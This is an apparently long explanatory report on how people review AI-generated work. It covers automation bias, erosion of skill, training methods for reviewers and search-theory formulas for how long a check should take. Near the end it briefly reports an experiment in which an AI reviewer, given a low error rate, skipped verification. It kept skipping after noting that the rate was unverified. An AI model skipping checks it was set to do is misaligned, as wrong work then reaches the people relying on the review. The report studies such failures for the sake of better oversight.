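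Trained clinicians also did worse than trainees when the tool was right. This may be due to chance because there were so few decisions, but a larger experiment with tutors found the same pattern. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Some of the questions came with an AI label that was right 80% of the time. The tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than the lay participants did, but also more of the right ones. The tutors judged 70.3% of the labelled questions correctly and the lay participants 74.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Following the label every time would have scored 80%.

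Whether the tutors' caution pays depends on the AI's error rate. They did 9.5 points better than lay participants on wrong labels and 7.2 points worse on right ones. If those gaps stayed the same, the tutors would come out ahead only when more than 43% of the labels were wrong:

9.5 × *q* > 7.2 × (1 − *q*), so *q* > 0.43.

If a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, caution pays at a lower error rate than this.

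The tutors' training had given them no advantage at this task. Without AI, they judged 69.6% of cases correctly, compared with 71.4% for the lay participants. The tutors' average age was 22, and both groups had just taken the same short lesson on praise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors overrode the AI because they were sceptical of it or confident in their own expertise. The advanced residents, by contrast, were better than their juniors at the work. An organisation that chooses reviewers by seniority or job title may therefore get people who reject more AI output without being better at spotting its errors. Asking candidates to do a few cases without AI would show how well they can do the task themselves.

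### How the skill wears away, or never forms

The advanced residents had learned their skill by doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation threatens that kind of learning for people who oversee industrial control systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong. But an operator who only watches gets no practice at control, and the skill fades. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

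The parallel with review isn't exact, because an analyst who checks drafts still opens filings and compares figures every day, and so keeps up part of the skill. But the analyst no longer practises deciding what belongs on the page, a skill also needed to notice when something is missing.

A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Sánchez reviews, provides the best-known evidence that experienced people can lose skill. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. At four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the tool arrived. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after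 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study has no comparison group, so something else may have changed over those months, most obviously the mix of patients. If doctors tended to use the AI for people who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the people they examined without it would have had fewer to find. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation and general trends over time, and notes that the data can't show whether any loss lasts. The data also don't show that the doctors had become less able. The doctors may have searched less hard in examinations without AI, and more practice would not necessarily fix that.

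Colonoscopy with AI can still be better than it was before AI was introduced. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, AI support raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A decline in unaided skill causes harm when the tool is unavailable or when it misses something, which is the situation a reviewer faces with every omission error.

The best direct evidence on people who are still learning is a randomised experiment from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them, either with an AI assistant or by hand. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, that group averaged 50% and the group that had worked by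 hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), which is the part of the quiz closest to review.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it do the coding or fix their errors tended to score poorly, while those who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written did much better. Shen and Tamkin assigned who got the assistant but not how they used it, so the more successful users may simply have been keener to learn. The experiment was also small and covered a single session with one library. A quiz taken minutes later can't show what people would remember after months on the job, or whether those who worked with AI would soon catch up.

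*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period but has no random assignment. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a signature of AI use in their practice records. Among most users, a stronger signature went with slower skill growth. This link did not appear among people connected to the teams for two elite student contests, the ICPC and the IOI. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, those who shifted more towards the signature tended to perform better without AI.

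The study's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group qualifies through contests held without AI. But anyone who qualified had to be good at programming, however they had used AI. Talent or motivation could explain both their results and how they used AI.

These findings fit the wider research. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI can improve people's work while they use it but leave their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results vary a lot with how people interact with the AI, and the paper does not treat them as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Usage records can't settle whether it is, because they show how people apply skills they already have. Employers face the same difficulty,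 since two junior analysts may hand in equally good AI-assisted briefings when only one of them could have written the briefing unaided or spotted what was missing from it.

### Keeping the skill

The oldest remedy is regular work without the system. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. In the briefing example, the analyst could write one in every ten one-page briefings by hand. A briefing written by hand takes 90 minutes and a reviewed draft takes 34, so this would add 56 minutes to every ten briefings, or about 16%.

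None of the studies described here tested whether such a schedule preserves the ability to review AI output. The colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt, because the doctors went on doing examinations without AI and their detection rate still fell. If they did lose skill, they may have needed more unaided work to prevent it, or feedback on what they had missed.

A second remedy is for juniors to attempt a case before they see the AI's answer. Pesapane recommends this order to protect against anchoring. It also gives juniors practice, and they can investigate any difference between their answer and the AI's. Sánchez proposes the same order for clinicians, but his review found no direct test of it.

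Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own decision first. Their experiment measured decisions on the day, so it doesn't show whether juniors who work this way become better reviewers. The results from the coding experiment suggest that juniors should also ask the AI to explain its answer, but a proper test would have to assign people at random either to ask for explanations or to delegate the task.

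An organisation also needs a way to notice when skill is slipping. Sánchez proposes periodically testing clinicians' competence without AI and recording how often they override it, and says that both measures still need validation. Such tests don't restore skill, but they can reveal a decline that doesn't show in ordinary performance figures. The fall in the Polish centres was visible only in examinations done without AI. A department whose staff always use the tool would have no results without AI to compare.

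## Training plans and how well they work

An organisation will probably send its reviewers on a course when they are new or their checking gets worse. Courses on checking AI output differ mainly in what trainees do. They may learn how AI works, read a warning that it makes mistakes, study where a particular system tends to fail, or practise with a system that makes mistakes during the training. Practice has the best evidence, but it mostly protects people against the kind of failure they practised on.

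### Learning how AI works

A short explanation of AI can make people more suspicious of it without making them better at spotting its errors. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had 19 final-year students at Estonian high schools spend about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. Another 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a ChatGPT answer they could accept or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

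The students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The students who had read the full text also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, almost twice the other group's 19.1%, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Over all eight puzzles, they made the wrong decision about ChatGPT's answer 43% of the time, compared with 38% in the other group. An experiment this small could easily miss a modest benefit, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts described a specific weakness, that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data.

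Other results favour specific content. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people and an automated aid performed substantially better together when the instructions explained simple features of the aid's algorithm. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) evaluated a brief workshop for middle-school pupils who used AI on science problems. Afterwards the pupils were less likely than a control group to accept a vague prompt, and they asked more follow-up questions when a vague prompt was likely to produce a poor answer. But they were not clearly better overall at telling vague prompts from precise ones, so part of the change may have been general caution.

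Some training improves the AI's advice more than the person's checking. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked the options in survival puzzles, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Some participants learned about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user, and the rest received general training in writing prompts. After the training, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants' wrong rankings, but errors still carried over from the conversation into its advice. A reviewer can have the same problem when asking an AI about a draft it wrote, because a question like "this revenue figure is right, isn't it?" invites agreement.

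### A 20-hour course for physicians

Four minutes of reading may be too little, but even a 20-hour course did not fully protect physicians against automation bias in the trial included in Sánchez's review. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan. The course covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

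The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other half received error-free ones. The physicians with faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

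These scores are averages across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice.

The trial shows that trained physicians were still vulnerable to faulty advice, but not whether the course made them less so, because both groups had taken it. Measuring the course's effect would take four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each given either sound or faulty advice. If untrained physicians lost 25 points to the same errors, compared with 14 for trained physicians, the course would have prevented a loss of 11 points.

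An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, because all 58 physicians had received training. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained physicians apparently did not follow some of its good advice. The 72 physicians in a later trial of confidence cues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had also all received training.

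Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, the 14 points measure the harm from bad advice in general, not a particular susceptibility to advice from machines. To test this, a trial would have to give some physicians the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment in Sánchez's review that labelled identical advice as coming from an AI or a human expert supports their view, because accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

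Other evidence is less favourable to the view that people are equally vulnerable to wrong advice from any source. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. However, the advisers argued their case in a live conversation, and the AI may simply have argued better. If people are equally vulnerable whatever the source, a course should spend less time on how AI works and more on how to test a claim against evidence.

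### Warning people about errors

Warnings take almost no effort to give, but their effect is unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings using an invented disease. Participants diagnosed patients by judging whether each tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for the first 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more on their own. Ten of the AI's suggestions were wrong, always on samples with the same mix of cells.

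In the first experiment, participants who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples. People who had read the same information phrased as 80% correct misclassified 20%, and people who had read neither misclassified 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and errors fell from about 30% to 17%.

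The third experiment repeated that general warning, but this time it barely helped. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been warned misclassified 32% of samples, compared with 35% for those who had not. A group that worked without AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so nearly all of these errors came from following advice that participants could have recognized as wrong.

When the AI was switched off, the warned group misclassified 15% of similar samples, the unwarned group 24% and the group that had never had AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes later. Their reason is that the unwarned group differed reliably from the group without AI and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak.

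Warnings may do little because people already know that AI makes mistakes. In the first experiment, participants who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed many of its wrong suggestions. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people with AI support said they had noticed errors.

A more useful warning would tell the reviewer what to do. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, people gave low ratings to notices such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct advice to double-check or verify results. Kelley and colleagues also suggest that regular users may find constant reminders unhelpful. The survey measured people's preferences but not how many errors they caught. Still, unlike a general notice, an instruction such as "check that the figure comes from the three-month column" gives an analyst a specific step to take.

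### Studying where a system fails

Teaching reviewers which kinds of task a system gets wrong goes a step further than warning them. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tested an automated method that sorted an AI's errors into groups, described each group in words and taught people the descriptions. After this training, people classified images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did no better on exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

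One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered to form patterns. To check this, they sorted questions by topic and calculated two quantities for each topic:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

A pattern is worth teaching if its coverage (the share of all faulty briefings that fit it) and its error ratio (faulty briefings to sound ones within it) are both high enough. Suppose an audit of 400 AI briefings finds 40 faulty ones, and 20 of those are among the 50 briefings that used scanned filings. Scanned filings then have a coverage of 50% and an error ratio of 20/30, or 0.67. A reviewer who takes extra care with these briefings, one in eight of the total, will be looking at half of the faulty ones. "Briefings about companies" would cover every error, but its error ratio is only 40/360,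 or 0.11. It includes all 400 briefings, so it doesn't help the reviewer decide where to look.

Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five topics above that level, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models therefore had teachable error patterns, but these covered a much smaller share of the better model's errors.

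The earlier teaching had failed partly because the descriptions were poor. When descriptions were rated from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the known patterns, those produced by Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 3.25 at best. Those from a language model that was simply given all the failed questions and asked what they had in common scored close to 4, which in practice meant they were detailed enough to teach from.

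The earlier study had also measured success by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help, but someone may know that an AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, then taught them the old, imperfect descriptions and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting where the AI would fail.

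The results varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Participants also saw the same questions both times, and the experiment had no untaught group for comparison. The most important limitation for reviewers is that the experiment measured whether people knew when to be suspicious, not whether they could then find the error.

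### Practising with a system that fails

The best experiments on practice come from industrial psychology and predate today's AI. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

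All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group, and the experimenter told those students afterwards how many faults they had detected. For the other group, the aid handled all ten faults correctly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

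When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too (an omission error), compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The practice made no difference to commission errors (accepting a wrong diagnosis), which 74% of all students made, with almost equal numbers in each group. Students who had practised with missed alarms looked at the readings more often when the aid gave no alarm, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others.

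Bahner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with the opposite kind of practice, in which students met false diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no output. A reviewer trained only on wrong figures may therefore get better at checking figures but remain just as likely to overlook a missing restatement.

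The untrained group had caught up by the second missed alarm, when 22% of them missed the fault, compared with 18% of the trained group. They had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Office workers rarely get such feedback, so those without training may never learn this.

Practice with false diagnoses can reduce commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students use a similar simulation. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis accepted the final one (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The counts are small, but the difference was statistically significant.

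One early failure had a lasting effect within the session. In the longer version of the experiment, the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Students' trust slowly recovered over that time, but those who had seen the early failure still looked up 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among the others.

Students who opened the evidence did not always catch the error. Five of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to reject it, but four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. An analyst can similarly look at the right line of the right filing and tick off a figure without really comparing the two numbers.

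*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. His experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students made errors even after practice. They also show that instructions alone achieve little, because every student had heard that the aid could fail. But practice with the right kind of failure did help, cutting errors by about three-quarters in both experiments, at least the first time the aid failed after training.

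Practice probably needs feedback to work. Jones and colleagues had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that had been told which answer to argue for. The AI was right in the first four conversations for some groups and wrong in all four for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned whether to trust the AI.

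Medical students also had trouble judging whether AI had helped them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 students attended a lecture on AI and then worked through a practice case, ranking possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so students could not tell from feeling influenced whether the AI had helped or harmed their accuracy. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss such cases with students afterwards.

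Seeing failures can also make people distrust a tool as a whole. In the experiment with AI-made diagrams, Anthis and colleagues found that people used the tool less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People seem to have responded more to the number of errors than to the kind. A course that shows trainees only failures could lead them to reject more correct work, as the text for Estonian students did.

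### A training plan

European law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, but Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define the competencies overseers need. Employers therefore have to work out much of the training content themselves. Nobody has tested the following plan as a whole, and the last column shows how much of each part is based on evidence.

| Part | What the reviewer does | Basis |
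|---|---|---|
| Common basics | Learns how the tool produces its output, what evidence to check and how to record an objection | Mixed results from short courses; the choice of content is a judgement |
| Failure patterns | Studies a few patterns from audits of the team's own outputs | One small experiment on predicting failures |
| Planted errors | Practises on the team's own tasks, with both wrong and missing content, and sees the answers | Experiments in process control and on feedback; applying them to office work is a judgement |
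| Correct outputs | Reviews sound drafts mixed in with the faulty ones | Evidence that training can increase false alarms; no test of this remedy |
| Test | Reviews new drafts before receiving sign-off rights | Judgement |
| Refresher | Practises on new failures when the system changes | Indirect evidence; the timing is a judgement |

For the analysts who check one-page briefings, the basics might take an hour and the practice a day. Practicing on twelve drafts at 34 minutes each takes just under seven hours. Seven drafts could be correct, three could contain a wrong figure, and two could omit something, such as a restatement or a note that the AI never opened one of the filings. After each draft, the trainer gives the answer and shows which document would have revealed the error. The analysts should also write the filing's figure beside the draft's before they accept it. This may help keep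 them from looking at a wrong figure without noticing the error, although nobody has tested it.

Nearly half of these drafts are faulty, far more than in normal work. Reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in class than at work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. The trainer should tell them this and give them the tool's actual error rate. Practice may not need so many faults, since a single early failure changed how students checked in the study by Reichenbach and colleagues.

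Planted errors suit figures and facts better than judgements, where the right answer may be debatable. A method from medicine may work better for judgements. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review of teaching methods, recommends that residents go through cases in which an AI disagreed with expert readers and keep a log, which teachers can assess, of their reasons for accepting or overriding the AI. A team that sorts insurance claims could do the same with claims that its senior staff decided differently from the AI. The recommendation is not based on a trial.

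The test should use drafts the trainee hasn't seen, and count missed errors and false alarms separately, because someone who rejects every draft will catch every error. A short test without AI should come first. Reichenbach and colleagues similarly required students to pass a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand before taking part in their experiment. Everyone in the experiment had passed, so it can't show how much the requirement helped. A handful of planted errors gives only a rough measure of one person's ability. Someone who narrowly fails might practise on more drafts and take another test, while a colleague continues to sign off their work.

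Staff should get refresher training when the system changes, because people don't reliably adjust on their own. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' trust in an automated system depended on its initial reliability and did not follow later changes, even though they received immediate feedback on their own performance. The failures that training needs to cover also change from one model to the next. For example, the GPT-6.2 models left out obstacles more often than their predecessor. After an update like that, two or three practice drafts containing the new kind of omission would take an analyst one to two hours.

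Any schedule for repeating the training when nothing has changed is a guess. The students in the longer version of Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment were still checking carefully after two hours, but the experiment ended then, and a reviewer may go months between errors. An organisation could find out how well the training lasts by giving its reviewers a few new practice drafts three months after the course and comparing the results with those of their original test.

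## How long a check should take

A trained reviewer with the right evidence still has to decide when to stop checking. In the briefing example, one analyst finished in thirty-four minutes and a colleague in six. The colleague clearly stopped too soon, but the first analyst may have spent too long. A longer check catches more errors, but it takes time from other work, and each extra minute tends to catch fewer errors than the last. Lijo gives a formula for the best stopping point. It treats a check as a search and draws on the theory Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy during the Second World War.

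### Checking as a search

Suppose a draft contains an error and the reviewer needs κ (kappa) minutes, on average, to find it. Koopman's theory describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the target is, and who therefore has the same chance of finding it in each minute of looking. The chance that the error is still undetected then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, and a check of *V* minutes has

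catch rate = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

If κ is 5, a five-minute check catches 63% of errors. Another five minutes catches 63% of those that remain, which brings the total to 86%.

An error that the reviewer finds takes *R* minutes to repair. An escaped error costs *c* minutes of rework later. With an error rate of *q*, the expected time per draft is

*V* + *q* × catch rate × *R* + *q* × (1 − catch rate) × *c*.

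Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute later. Catching an error saves *c* − *R* minutes, and the chance of catching one at the start of a check is about *q*/κ per minute. Checking therefore pays only when the error rate exceeds a threshold, which Lijo writes as *q*†:

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

As the check goes on, the share of drafts with an undetected error falls. The reviewer should stop when that share reaches *q*†, which happens after

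best checking time = κ × ln(*q*/*q*†).

Lijo's example uses illustrative values of 5 minutes for κ, 10 for *R* and 600 for *c*, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the formulas give the following results.

| Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Drafts with an escaped error | Expected minutes per draft, with repair and rework |
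|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 63% | 3.7% | 27.7 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.4% | 19.0 |
| 12.3 (best) | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 15 | 95% | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.02% | 31.1 |

Cutting the check from 12.3 minutes to 5 saves 7.3 minutes per draft. But the share of drafts with errors that escape the check rises from 0.85% to 3.7%, and those extra errors are expected to take up about 16.7 minutes per draft later. The organisation therefore loses roughly nine minutes per draft on average, even though its reviewers appear to work faster.

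The total hardly changes between 10 and 15 minutes, so an organisation can set the time approximately, but it needs a reasonable estimate of how much work an escaped error causes. Recipients of workslop reported spending almost two hours on each instance. If a wrong figure caused only that much work, the best check of the same draft would take about 4 minutes. If it led to a hundred hours of rework, the best check would take about 24 minutes.

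The reviewer may also count only part of the rework. If they count the first hour and not the other nine, their threshold is 10% and they will see no reason to check these drafts.

### What a better AI changes

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the best check shortens from 12.3 minutes to 8.9, but errors still escape in 0.85% of drafts. At an error rate of 1%, the best check takes less than a minute and the escape rate is still 0.85%. This is because a reviewer who follows the formula stops when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, however high it was at the start. Escaped errors become rarer only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, and at that point checking is no longer worth the time.

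Until an AI is good enough that its drafts need no checking, improving it therefore mainly saves time. An organisation can improve quality instead. If it kept the 12.3-minute check after the error rate fell to 5%, it would halve its escaped errors, for an expected extra time of about one minute per draft.

Making errors easier to find shortens the check and lets fewer errors escape. If each figure in the briefing came with a link to the right line of the filing, κ might fall from 5 minutes to 2.5. With the error rate still at 10%, the best check would take 7.9 minutes, and 0.42% of drafts would contain an escaped error. The expected total would fall from 18.3 minutes to 11.4. If the AI instead made half as many errors but they were no easier to find, the expected total would be 14.4 minutes.

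These comparisons assume that a better AI's remaining errors are no harder to spot. If the error rate halved to 5% but each error took twice as long to find, the best check would last 10.8 minutes and reviewers would miss errors in 1.7% of drafts, twice as many as before. The expected total would rise to 21.3 minutes, so an organisation that compared AI systems only by their error rates would choose the wrong one.

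### When the reviewer overrates the AI

A reviewer who thinks the AI is more reliable than it is will stop too early. Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The best check for a 1% error rate lasts 0.8 minutes, so the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes of checking and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts. If the reviewer's estimate is too low by a factor of *m*, and the reviewer still does some checking, the expected loss in minutes per draft is

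κ × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Here *m* is 10 and the loss is 33.5 minutes. Smaller misjudgements cause much smaller losses. For example, a reviewer who believes the rate is 5% loses 1.5 minutes per draft.

Underrating the AI does less harm than overrating it by the same factor. A reviewer who believes that every draft contains an error checks for 23.9 minutes and wastes 7, because a needless check can waste no more than the time it takes. Lijo concludes that reviewers should err on the side of distrust. That advice is sound for deciding how long to check, but the model leaves out false alarms. Reviewers whose distrust leads them to reject more drafts, as the Estonian students did with ChatGPT's answers, can do harm that the formula doesn't include.

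In one experiment, management consultants worked faster but made more mistakes with AI, as they would if they overrated it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whose results Lijo reanalyses, chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work (11.5/0.245). The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them. The published data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

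Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers isolated the effect of overrating the accuracy of the work being checked. The instructions counted each look at a company's figures as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours lost. Nine looks covered the whole briefing. The true error rate was 30%. When the AI reviewer was told this rate, it checked every time, and no wrong figure got through in 40 briefings. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefings, and 22.5% of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. By the times in the instructions, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per briefing, but 135 minutes were lost to errors.

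Warning the AI to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The result comes from one AI model following costs given in its instructions, and people might respond differently to the same information. Still, an organisation that gives its reviewers an error rate should take it from audits of similar work, not from the vendor's claims.

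### Where the formulas fail

In the model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, and a reviewer who finds it repairs it correctly. The reviewer also knows the error rate, sets the length of the check in advance and keeps checking after finding an error. Most of these assumptions don't hold in real reviews, and dropping some of them changes the advice.

The briefing, for example, has only nine figures, so a reviewer can finish checking it. Suppose comparing a figure with a filing takes three minutes and always reveals any error in the figure. If a single error is equally likely to be in any of the nine figures, the ninth comparison is worth as much as the first. The best policy is then to check all nine figures when the error rate is above about 4.6% (27/590) and none when it is below. Lijo's AI reviewers behaved much like this, making either nine comparisons or none in 96% of the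 reviews in which they knew the true error rate. The search formula suits a long contract or a large program better, because a reviewer can read all of it and still miss the error.

Lijo also tried other assumptions about how the chance of finding an error changes during a check. With these assumptions, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Overrating the AI still made reviewers faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other, so that result is more dependable than the exact number of minutes.

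Reviewers will miss some errors however long the check lasts. An analyst who never learned to read a quarterly filing can look at the wrong column for an hour without noticing anything. If a fifth of errors were of this kind, the best check in the main example would take 11.2 minutes, and 2.8% of drafts would still contain an error afterwards, including 2% with an error that this reviewer could never find. A better AI would then improve quality as well as speed, because it would make fewer of these errors. Training the reviewer or assigning a different one would also improve quality.

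Repeating a check probably helps less than it would if the rounds were independent, because an analyst who misread the columns in the first round will probably misread them again in the second. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes independence in its model of a worker who checks an AI's output over several rounds. The chance that an error survives every round is then the product of its chances of surviving each one. On that assumption, two five-minute checks catch 86% of errors, the same as one ten-minute check.

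### What happens when people have less time

In a small experiment published in 2015, radiologists missed more when they had to read faster. The researchers measured the usual speed of five radiologists. Each then read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at that speed and 12 of similar complexity twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse when hurried.

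The experiment involved no AI, and it tested only two speeds, which is too few to show whether the catch rate follows the curve in the model. The results are shares of all scans, including any with nothing important to find, so they don't give the radiologists' catch rate.

In Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin warn against drawing general conclusions from a few radiologists reading a few scans, and argue that a reader's speed does not determine accuracy. Some researchers expect specialists to be both faster and more accurate on the scans they know best.

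Both views can be right, because one compares different people and the other compares the same person at different speeds. In the model, a specialist might have a κ of 2.5 minutes and a generalist might have one of 5 minutes. The specialist's best check is shorter and lets fewer errors through, but either would miss more errors by hurrying. A manager who gives everyone only the time a specialist needs would therefore get worse work from the generalist.

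Colonoscopy provides a closer test of the curve, because doctors inspect the bowel for a measurable time as they withdraw the instrument. NEJM Clinician describes a trial that randomly assigned 200 patients to a first inspection of three or six minutes, followed by a second of six minutes. The first inspection missed 48% of adenomas when it lasted three minutes and 23% when it lasted six. The search formula predicts almost exactly this result. If three minutes leave 48% of adenomas undetected, another three should leave 48% of those, or 23% of the total. The close match may be partly luck, because the trial included only two durations and four doctors.

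Checking for longer than six minutes can reduce misses further. In a randomised trial with 733 people, the miss rate was 36.6% for first inspections of six minutes and 14.5% for those of nine minutes. The trial probably exaggerates this gap, because the six-minute group had a nine-minute second inspection and the nine-minute group had a six-minute one, so the second inspection was more likely to reveal what the six-minute group had missed. The six-minute miss rate was also much higher than in the earlier trial, so an organisation can't assume that a value of κ measured elsewhere will apply to its own checks.

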